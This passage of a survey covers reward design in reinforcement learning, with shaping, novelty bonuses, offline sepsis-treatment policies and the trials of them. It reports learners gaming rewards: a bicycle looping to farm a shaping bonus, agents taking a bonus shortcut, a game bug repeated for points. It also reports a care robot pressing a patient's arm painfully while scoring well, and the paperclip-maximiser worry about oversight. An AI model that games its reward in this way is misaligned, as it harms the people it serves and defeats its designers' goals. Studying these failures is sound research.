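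A designer could avoid the problem by rewarding the robot only for putting forks on the left. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. But such a reward may rank other policies incorrectly. If a candle blocks the left side of the second plate, the robot should put both forks on the right, which earns 0. Putting the first fork on the left and the second on the right earns 1, so the robot will set the table wrongly. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly because learners in complex environments often can't find the best one.

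#### Adding memory

The robot can satisfy the original goal if the state also records where the first fork went. The reward is then 1 if the second fork matches the first and 0 otherwise, so both acceptable policies earn 1 and both unacceptable ones earn 0.

A *reward machine*, a small program that runs alongside the environment and tracks the events that matter to the goal, applies the same idea to longer tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this memory turns a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one, so standard algorithms work again. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves, for a similar device, that the best policy needs only the current states of the environment and the device.

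Adding a reward machine makes the learning problem larger. An environment with 1,000 states and a reward machine with eight can have up to 8,000 combined states. A robot only has to remember the position of one fork to make ten places match, but if it has to copy an arrangement of ten forks that it saw once, and each fork can be in two positions, it has to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. The designer also has to know in advance which events are worth remembering.

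### When does a reward exist?

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what must be true of a person's preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, for a Markov reward to reproduce those preferences. The preferences must meet five conditions, four of which come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

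| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent | Having no view on how to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C | Preferences that go in a circle |
| Independence | If you prefer A to B, you prefer a chance of A to an equal chance of B, when everything else is the same | Preferring A to B only when A is certain |
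| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of disaster, however small |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same event before two futures may shrink the difference between them, but never reverses it | Wanting the second fork to match the first |

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions, and they checked the proof in Lean. The discount factor may vary from step to step.

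Temporal indifference is the condition that memory can replace. If preferences meet the other four, each history has a utility u, and the designer can pay

reward = u(history after this step) − u(history before it)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Such a reward function always exists in principle, but it may require a complete record of that history. If preferences break one of the other four conditions, no single reward function can reproduce them, even with unlimited memory.

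#### Do people meet the conditions?

People often violate the independence axiom. In a 1979 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The 20% and 25% gambles are equivalent to a one-in-four chance of getting the original options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the guaranteed 3,000 to also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

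Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour differs from the goals they would state, and that a goal can be rational even if the person who has it isn't. This is reasonable when a designer writes the reward and can correct for that difference, but less convincing when developers train a reward model on people's actual choices, because the model has to fit one consistent scale to choices that may be inconsistent.

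Violations of completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared, are harder to dismiss as mistakes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject the idea that some values are incomparable. A designer can always assign relative weights to justice and mercy, but the reward then reflects a decision that the person with the goal may never have made.

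### Several objectives

Suppose a bus company can send ten buses a day to village A, ten to village B, or four to each. A planner who wants the worse-served village to have as many buses as possible chooses to send four to each.

No weighted sum of the two villages' buses favours the plan that gives each village four. With weights w and 1 − w, that plan always scores 4. The other two plans each give one village ten buses and the other none, and the better of them scores at least 5. Tossing a coin between those two plans would give each village five buses on average, but one village would still end up with none.

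Skalse and Abate proved that if any Markov reward ranks policies in the same way as a rule for combining several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. So, except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward cannot represent rules that maximise the worst result, count how many targets a policy meets or put objectives in strict order of priority.

The alternative is *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which keeps a separate reward for each objective. The disadvantage is that no single policy is best until someone supplies a rule for choosing. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the rule is a smooth formula, a policy-gradient method could maximise it directly. Some methods instead compute a set of policies, each of which can improve on one objective only by doing worse on another, and let people choose among them.

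Several rewards together can require the two forks to match without using memory, if the robot's policy is deterministic. Ignoring discounting, suppose one reward gives +1 for putting the fork on the left at the first place and −1 for putting it on the left at the second, and another reward reverses the signs. If neither total may be negative, a deterministic robot must make the forks match. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of rewards can pick it out in this way. But a robot that places each fork at random also meets the condition, because it averages zero on both rewards, even though its forks match only half the time.

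### Aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns a total reward of 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing the other half. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, so a standard learner chooses it. A cautious designer might prefer to maximise the average square root of the total reward, which is 2.24 for the safe policy and 1.66 for the gamble.

The designer can't produce this caution by adjusting the Markov reward. Skalse and Abate proved that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, any two Markov rewards that rank all sequences of events the same way give returns that differ at most by a shift and a change of scale. Shifting or rescaling the returns doesn't make a learner more cautious.

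This goal can also be written as a sum of rewards if the state includes the total so far. The reward at each step is then the increase in the total's square root, and without discounting these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. Silver and colleagues were therefore right that a single reward can represent risk-averse goals, because in their formulation the reward can depend on the whole history. The learner then needs a value for every combination of situation and running total, since whether a gamble is worthwhile depends on the total so far.

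Some measures of risk also violate independence, and adding memory does not fix this. Suppose a designer scores policies by their average return minus four times the variance. A policy that returns 1 or 0 with equal probability scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than a certain return of 0. No single reward can reproduce this ranking while also ranking 1 above 0, because the policy's expected reward would have to lie between the rewards for 1 and 0.

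*Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* optimises such measures directly, but it loses the guarantee that a policy can ignore the past, and a poorly chosen measure can lead to absurd decisions like refusing the ticket. Related *distributional* methods learn the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports that researchers have combined these methods with a running total to express goals such as keeping the return within a range.

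### Limits and unacceptable outcomes

Suppose a factory may emit at most 1 ton of pollution a day on average. It has three settings.

| Setting | Profit | Emissions (tons) | Profit minus a penalty of λ per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half power | 4 | 1 | 4 − λ |
| Full power | 10 | 2 | 10 − 2λ |

The best policy is to run at full power on a random half of the days, which earns 5 a day and just meets the limit. If the penalty is below 5, the learner always runs at full power and breaks the limit. If it is above 5, the learner always stays idle. At exactly 5, full power and idling score the same, so the learner has no reason to choose the best policy. A fixed penalty caused a similar difficulty in the design of the MuZero video encoder.

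A *constrained Markov decision process* states the limit separately and maximises profit subject to it. Algorithms for this often adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the policy is over the limit and lowering it otherwise. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the best policy may then have to act at random and may depend on where the system starts, whereas an ordinary reward always allows a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

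A limit on the average also allows individual days to exceed it. The factory emits twice the limit on half of its working days, which would be unacceptable if the limit applied to injuries. For outcomes that must never happen, Shakerinava and colleagues study preferences in which even the smallest chance of disaster outweighs any gain. No finite penalty can express such preferences. With a penalty of 1 million, for example, a learner would accept a risk of slightly less than one in a million for a gain of 1.

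Their alternative is a *lexicographic* reward, a list of numbers that the program compares in order, as a dictionary sorts words letter by letter. The program compares policies first by the probability of avoiding disaster, and considers ordinary reward only to break ties. Under mild conditions, a deterministic policy is again best from every starting state. However, the designer gives up any trade-off between safety and reward. A delivery robot would never leave its depot if leaving added a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident. People accept a small risk of death when they cross the street to buy coffee, so most of us probably accept such trade-offs. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives with no trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

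### Knowing the environment

Some of these goals can be written as a sum of rewards when the designer knows exactly where the system will operate. Suppose that, in a particular warehouse, any two available policies either have the same risk of disaster or differ in risk by at least one in a million, and that their other rewards differ by at most 100. A penalty of more than 100 million for a disaster then ranks the policies exactly as the lexicographic reward does. The same penalty could fail in a warehouse where the differences in risk are smaller.

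The instruction "always be able to return to the start" is a similar case. It concerns what the learner could do, while an ordinary reward depends on what it does. In a known environment, the designer can list every state with no way back and penalise entering any of them. Skalse and Abate proved that an equivalent reward exists for each environment, but that no single reward works for all of them. They consider making the list impractical because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unfamiliar environments. It is more practical for a system with a good model, which could identify the dead ends itself.

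*The Reward Hypothesis is False* treats multi-objective, risk-averse and "able to return" tasks together as a disproof of the hypothesis. This is fair if a reward must be Markov, use the original state and work in every environment. If the designer may add memory or tailor the reward to one environment, many of the counterexamples can be written as rewards with enough effort. The goals that still cannot be, in general, are those that violate completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity, such as limits on averages, variance penalties and absolute priorities.

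### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses several of these limits to argue against Silver and colleagues, who had set aside multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem would also solve. Vamplew and colleagues replied that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They also argued that a learner with separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change, and can explain a decision by showing which objectives it traded off.

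Vamplew and colleagues argue from biology that animals have separate drives for food, water, companionship and so on, with no signal in the brain that combines them at a fixed rate. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence against fixed weights, but a single reward can depend on the state, which can include hunger. They also accept that evolution optimises one thing, reproductive success, and that it produced animals with many drives.

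Vamplew and colleagues object to the pebble collector on safety grounds. The collector closely resembles the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. A system could become highly intelligent by pursuing a reward that leaves out most of what people care about. If so, *Reward is enough* could be correct about intelligence and still be a dangerous plan. Vamplew and colleagues think that separate objectives would make such a system easier to oversee, but admit that these would not guarantee control over a system more intelligent than people.

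The expressivity theorems don't refute *Reward is enough*, because a reward that cannot express every human goal might still produce every ability. Other critics doubt that the hypothesis is specific enough to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it almost meaninglessly vague and says that its supporters offer only examples consistent with it. This criticism is partly right, because if an environment requires an ability, any system that succeeds there must have it, almost by definition. The testable part is the conjecture that trial and error would produce the ability in practice. Language models, today's most general systems, are weak evidence for that conjecture because they learned from human text before their reward training.

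*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) traces the hypothesis to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of economic theory, and to radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished their view from behaviourism on the grounds that their learners can build and use internal states. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argues that evolution is open-ended, unlike the pursuit of a fixed objective that the reward hypothesis describes.

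Markov rewards remain standard despite their limits, largely because they are convenient to compute with, as Abel and Ho point out. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still argues for replacing rewards with explicit goals and constraints. Its example is a long adventure game like *Zelda*, where a reward for finishing expresses the goal perfectly, but no known way of breaking up the value function solves the game.

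## Why can a correct reward still be too hard to find?

A program that never finishes *Zelda* never receives the reward for finishing it. Such a reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere, so the program learns nothing from most trials.

Suppose success requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. A program that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million runs (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and each additional choice doubles the number of runs needed. If the program instead gets a small reward for each correct choice, and a run ends at the first mistake, it needs only about 11 runs, because on average ten of its first guesses are wrong and each wrong guess ends a run.

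The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a pyramid full of traps. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), finishing the first level requires visiting at least 15 of its 24 rooms, collecting three of the four keys and saving two of them until the third-to-last room.

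### Partial credit

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit. They trained a small language model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. They used three rewards:

- **Exact match** gives 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word and 0 otherwise.
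- **Word overlap** gives partial credit. If the right answer is "Marie Curie", the answer "Curie" earns 0.67.
- **Word overlap with a floor** also gives 0.1 to a wrong answer in the correct format.

The untrained model got 9.2% of test answers exactly right. After up to 180 training steps, the model averaged 27.1% with the exact-match reward, 30.5% with word overlap and 30.7% with the floor. The exact-match reward came last with all three random seeds, even though the test also measured exact matches.

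The likely reason is that the model learns nothing from a group-relative update when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. Early in training, about 5% of answers were exact matches. If every question were equally hard, all five attempts in a group would fail 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Word-overlap rewards can still differ among five wrong answers. Jayadas and colleagues did not record how often groups had identical rewards, so this explanation is untested.

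The models trained on exact matches also failed to finish 22.8% of their attempts at multi-step questions, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the others. Under the exact-match reward, a wrong answer earns no more than an unfinished attempt, so the model gains nothing by learning to finish.

All-or-nothing rewards may just take longer to work. One exact-match run improved from 24.9% to 31.8% when training continued to 310 steps. Jayadas and colleagues also cite an experiment on larger models in which rewarding word overlap did worse than rewarding exact matches, because the models stopped giving final answers. Partial credit can also inflate the training score. In one set of runs, the reward with the floor produced the highest training score but the lowest rate of exact matches.

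### Reward shaping

Adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily change the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a bicycle a few positions from its destination. Each move loses 1 point, and arriving earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the destination. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by arriving.

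In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

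F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the learner did on the way. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

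For the bicycle, the potential could rise by 3 with each position. A move back then loses the 3 that the move forward gained, so going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus. Swift's reward for getting closer to the next gate has nearly this form. Any other bonus that depends only on the latest step will change the best policy in some environment, though it may be harmless in the one the designer has in mind.

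The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that for some common algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting with value estimates based on the potential. The bonus therefore gives the learner a head start if those estimates are good, but the learner has to unlearn bad ones. The ideal potential is the true value function, because every mistake would then be penalised immediately, but a designer who knew that function would not need learning. In a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally, but that their scale mattered much less than that of ordinary bonuses.

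### Rewards written by language models

Designing a good shaping reward takes an expert many attempts, but language models can now do much of this work. The model writes a reward function as code, a simulator trains a policy with it, and the model revises the code based on the results.

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, tested this on ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, such as stacking blocks and opening a bottle. Policies rewarded only for success succeeded 1.4% of the time on average, compared with 91.8% for policies trained with the best rewards their system wrote. Although success was almost useless as a reward for training a policy from scratch, it worked well for comparing trained policies, and the success rate still determined which reward was best.

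Five earlier methods, given the same language model and the same budget of 128 rewards per task, averaged between 64.0% and 79.2%. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unused evidence. In tests of an older method, 77% of the rewards it tried neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their system gives the language model access to the full record of attempts, including failures. The system improved results most in running a simulated power grid, where useful feedback was rarest, and did not improve them in controlling traffic lights, where the existing reward already measured delays at every step.

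Revising a reward eventually stops helping. On the hardest hand tasks, the new system levelled off after about 30 rewards, and the older methods then closed most of the gap. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six methods and found diminishing returns, probably because later revisions mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. Of 30 design choices it tested, only four clearly helped. Some high-scoring policies also behaved in unwanted ways. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

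### Bonuses for novelty

A designer who doesn't know which steps lead to the goal can reward the learner for finding anything new. The program adds a bonus i to the task's own reward, for example

i = 1/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of times it has visited state s. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This works in a small maze, but a video game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice, so almost every count would be 1.

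In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) measured novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for screens the program has seen. The predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of screen and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus.

Earlier methods often rewarded a learner for errors in predicting the next screen. Such a learner could get stuck watching a television that shows random static, because it could never learn to predict the next image. The random network avoids this problem because it always gives the same output for the same screen.

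With this bonus and no game points, the program consistently found more than half the rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. When it also received points, the best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Most of the experiments used about 2 billion frames of play.

How the program counted rewards after death also mattered. If the expected bonuses stop when the game ends, the program has less reason to risk a dangerous jump towards an unexplored room. Burda and colleagues therefore counted bonuses from the next game too. They could not do the same for game points, because the program might then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. So they used two value functions, one for each kind of reward.

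*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several exploration bonuses on the same learner. All did much better than random exploration, but an older bonus based on estimated counts did as well as the newer ones, so some of the apparent progress had come from better learners.

Another approach, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It finished the first level within 57.6 million frames, according to *TopoExplore* (2026). This version was helped by extra information, such as the current room and the keys the player held.

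#### A bonus with a shortcut

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used automated search to design a bonus for simple grid worlds with keys and doors. The bonus could reward seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. The search tried 240 combinations of settings on two tasks, and Metoyer then tested a winner on a third. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning scores higher.

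| Bonus | Search task 1 | Search task 2 | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Plain novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Found by search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The bonus found by search helped on every task, including the new one. The hand-designed bonus did better on the new task, but its designers had specified which key and door events mattered.

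Metoyer then retrained agents on the first task with one extra action that immediately gave them the whole bonus, without their having to touch a key or a door. Their score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, less than half the score with no bonus. The search had not protected against this shortcut because it did not exist at the time.

In Metoyer's earlier work with a hand-designed bonus, the agents stopped solving the task after such an action became available, even though solving it was still the best policy. A bonus can therefore cause failure without changing the best policy, by making that policy harder to find.

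### Deceptive rewards

A reward can be too sparse to give any direction, or it can be *deceptive* and lead away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare a deceptive reward to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. A player who touches a certain platform while carrying a key loses the key and gains points. A new key eventually appears in the first room, so a program can repeat this forever and never leave the level. The researchers had to detect the bug on screen and discard any attempt that used it.

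Lehman and Stanley studied deception with a simulated robot in a maze. They evolved the neural network that controlled it, by repeatedly selecting some networks and making altered copies of them. In one version, they selected the networks that brought the robot closest to the goal in a straight line. In the other, called *novelty search*, they selected those that brought it somewhere new. A network's novelty was the average distance

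ρ = (1/k)·Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

between the robot's final position x and the k nearest final positions μᵢ of other networks, past and present. The program checked whether the robot had reached the goal only to decide when to stop.

| Selection | Easier maze | Harder maze | Harder maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the goal | 40 of 40 runs solved | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Most novel | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
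| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tested |

In the harder maze, dead ends lead close to the goal, and the real route first leads away from it. Selecting robots for closeness to the goal filled the dead ends with robots and did no better than random selection. Novelty search soon ran out of new places in the dead ends and then explored other parts of the maze.

Novelty search failed without the outer walls because the robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Its success also depended on how "new" was defined. When Lehman and Stanley defined it by the robot's distance from the goal instead of its position, novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because a robot in a dead end looked the same as one on the right path at the same distance from the goal.

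The straight-line distance used to guide the search was deceptive, not the goal. The distance along the corridors would have been an excellent guide, but the designer would have needed to know the way through the maze to calculate it.

### Does discovery need an objective?

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley extend the argument to discovery in general: the more ambitious an objective is, the less a score based on it helps guide the search, so it may sometimes be better to search without an objective. Some evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where users bred striking pictures by repeatedly choosing images they liked. When researchers later gave the same algorithm some of those pictures as targets, it could not reproduce them.

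The discovery systems described earlier are strong evidence against giving up objectives altogether. AlphaTensor, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve all optimised fixed scores and found things that people had failed to find. A search for novelty alone would probably not have found them, because there are endless new ways to multiply matrices inefficiently, just as there were endless new places outside the open maze.

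However, these systems did not just take the step that raised the score most. AlphaTensor's value function let it consider moves that make the array look worse, such as the opening of Strassen's method. AlphaProof practised on easier variants of its hardest problems. Li and colleagues describe similar precautions in systems that evolve programs. FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, divides its programs into separate groups, which helps stop one early success from taking over. ShinkaEvolve rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones, using novelty as a means of reaching a fixed objective.

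The Riemann hypothesis was an extremely ambitious objective, and Lean gives no credit for a nearly complete proof. Alpöge and Claude still reached it by aiming for it, but they started from ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, so they did not have to find every intermediate result themselves. Ambitious objectives can evidently work when useful intermediate results already exist or the search can produce them. The case for novelty is strongest when nobody can tell which intermediate results will be useful.

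## What happens when trials are few, mistakes are costly or conditions change?

A program searching for a proof can fail a million times and lose only computing time, but no hospital would let a program experiment on patients this way. Researchers have therefore tried to learn treatment policies from records of how doctors treated past patients, most often those with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

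### Learning to treat sepsis from records

Doctors give many septic patients fluid through a vein and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much fluid can harm the organs, and nobody knows the best doses for each patient. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) treats choosing the doses as a reward problem, using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the end of the record, then positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

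The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from 17,083 patients and sorted them at each step into one of 750 states. It tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In 2018, Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that its decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. But no patient had received treatment under the policy. The developers had estimated its value from patients whom doctors had treated without it.

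### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Estimating how well one policy would do from data gathered under another is called *off-policy evaluation*. The standard method, importance weighting, gives each patient's record the weight

w = product over all steps of π_new(a|s) / π_doctors(a|s)

which is how much more likely the new policy was than the doctors to produce that series of treatments. The weighted average of the outcomes then estimates the new policy's value. If the new policy always makes the same choice in a given state, a record counts only if the doctors made that choice at every step.

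If doctors agree with the new policy 70% of the time at each step, only about 1% of patient records would match it for all 13 steps, the average stay in the sepsis data (0.7¹³). Out of 3,855 test patients, about 37 would remain, each representing roughly 100 others. One more death among the 37 would raise the estimated death rate by nearly 3 percentage points.

The problem was worse in the real data, where Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 of 3,855 patients matched their learned policy, and those patients stayed for 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. With one estimator, the best-scoring policy was never to give fluid or vasopressors, because the patients who matched it had not been ill enough to need them.

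The AI Clinician's developers answered similar criticism in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that one can infer little where the two policies differ, and that their estimate might be biased. The problem remains with newer models. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee et al. (2026) calculated that 500 test patients gave as much information about their policy as 1.9 equally weighted patients would. One patient had two-thirds of the total weight.

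#### A reward that measures how ill the patient was

*Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a value function to predict the new policy's results, so it doesn't need whole histories that match the new policy's choices. Its predictions are still extrapolated where the data contain few examples of those choices, and it uses the specified reward without checking whether it is the right one.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) applied reward maximisation to data from 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 to 6. One learned policy appeared to beat the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002 once the reward also penalised early deterioration. But disability depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, and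 based the reward only on the difference between actual and predicted disability.

| Patient | Expected disability | Actual disability | Original reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe stroke | 4 | 3 | −3/6 = −0.50 | +1/6 = +0.17 |
| Mild stroke | 1 | 2 | −2/6 = −0.33 | −1/6 = −0.17 |

In this simplified example, the original reward favours whatever treatment the second patient received, even though that patient did worse than expected. When Rhee adjusted the penalty for deterioration in the same way, the policy's apparent gain fell by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment can also remove some real benefit, so it tests the claim but does not measure the treatments' effects.

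### Why offline learning overrates the unknown

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records included almost no untreated cases that could have contradicted the algorithm's estimate that withholding treatment might be better.

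An offline learner cannot try the action to check its estimate, so the error remains. The error can also spread, because value-learning rules often update the estimate for the current state using the highest estimate in the next state.

The usual remedy, as with Dreamer 4, is to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Some methods only allow actions that appear in the data for similar states. Others subtract a penalty, for example by choosing the action with the highest

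Q(s, a) + α · log π_doctors(a|s)

With α = 0.1, an action that doctors choose half the time loses 0.07, and one they choose once in a thousand cases loses 0.69. The policy will pick the rare action over the common one only if its estimated value is at least 0.62 higher.

This makes both disastrous recommendations and discoveries less likely. Gottesman and colleagues accept that limit. They argue that records can show which of the doctors' decisions worked best, but that nobody should expect them to reveal a brilliant treatment no doctor has tried. In Rhee's study, none of the five offline methods showed a gain over the doctors. One of them, plain imitation, did about as well as the doctors it copied. The fusion controller trained on recorded discharges had similar limits, but its developers could run it on the machine and measure the result.

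### What trials had shown by 2026

The strongest evidence from records is for a policy for starting vasopressin, a drug that doctors sometimes add to norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained the policy on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on records from 227 other American hospitals. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. When doctors' actions agreed with the policy, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower.

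The result lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. In *ABC’S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out that the analysis left out antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection, both of which affect survival. They also question the reward, which gave −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so more than 20 reductions over a long stay could outweigh a death.

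Kalimouttou and colleagues say that the policy needs randomised trials before doctors use it. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes an ongoing trial in Utah and Idaho that addresses a simpler question. Its 13 hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is low and starting it when that dose is high.

Research on a related question shows why such trials matter. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine observational studies of starting vasopressors early. Four found fewer deaths, one found more, three found no difference, and one found a benefit only in patients with a particular pattern of low blood pressure. Two randomised trials, with about 2,500 patients in total, compared less fluid and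 earlier vasopressors with the opposite approach, and neither found a difference in its main outcome. The AI Clinician's advice was, on average, similar to the first approach, but these trials do not refute it, because it varied the doses from patient to patient.

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) identified ten randomised trials of such systems. Eight improved some measure of care, such as how early staff noticed a decline, but only two reduced deaths. The systems in those two trials predicted or warned of illness and left treatment to doctors. The registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* (Veeva) describes a study in which the AI Clinician itself ran live in intensive care for doctors to evaluate, but its 64 participants are far too few to measure an effect on survival.

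Two trials outside intensive care had faster feedback and safer actions:

- **Insulin doses.** *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a policy that learned from a model of patients. In a trial with 16 hospital patients, average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L without any severe lows. There was no comparison group, so ordinary hospital care might have achieved some or all of this.
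- **Reminders to walk.** Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, let a program learn by live trial which messages to send to Fitbit users, since a badly chosen message does no harm. After two months, its users walked 210 more steps a day than people who got no messages. Its advantage over randomly chosen messages was no longer statistically significant.

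Doctors can also treat a learned policy's advice as one opinion among several. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 physicians six difficult cases with imperfect AI advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56% of the time, but would have done so only 32% of the time if they had always followed the advice.

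Even a trial that settles whether a policy saves lives can't settle whether survival is the right reward for every patient. Matthieu Komorowski, who led the work on the AI Clinician, and four colleagues argue in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026) that sepsis is sometimes part of the natural end of life. They warn that counting every death as a failure in the data pushes models towards ever more aggressive treatment.

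### Exploring without causing harm

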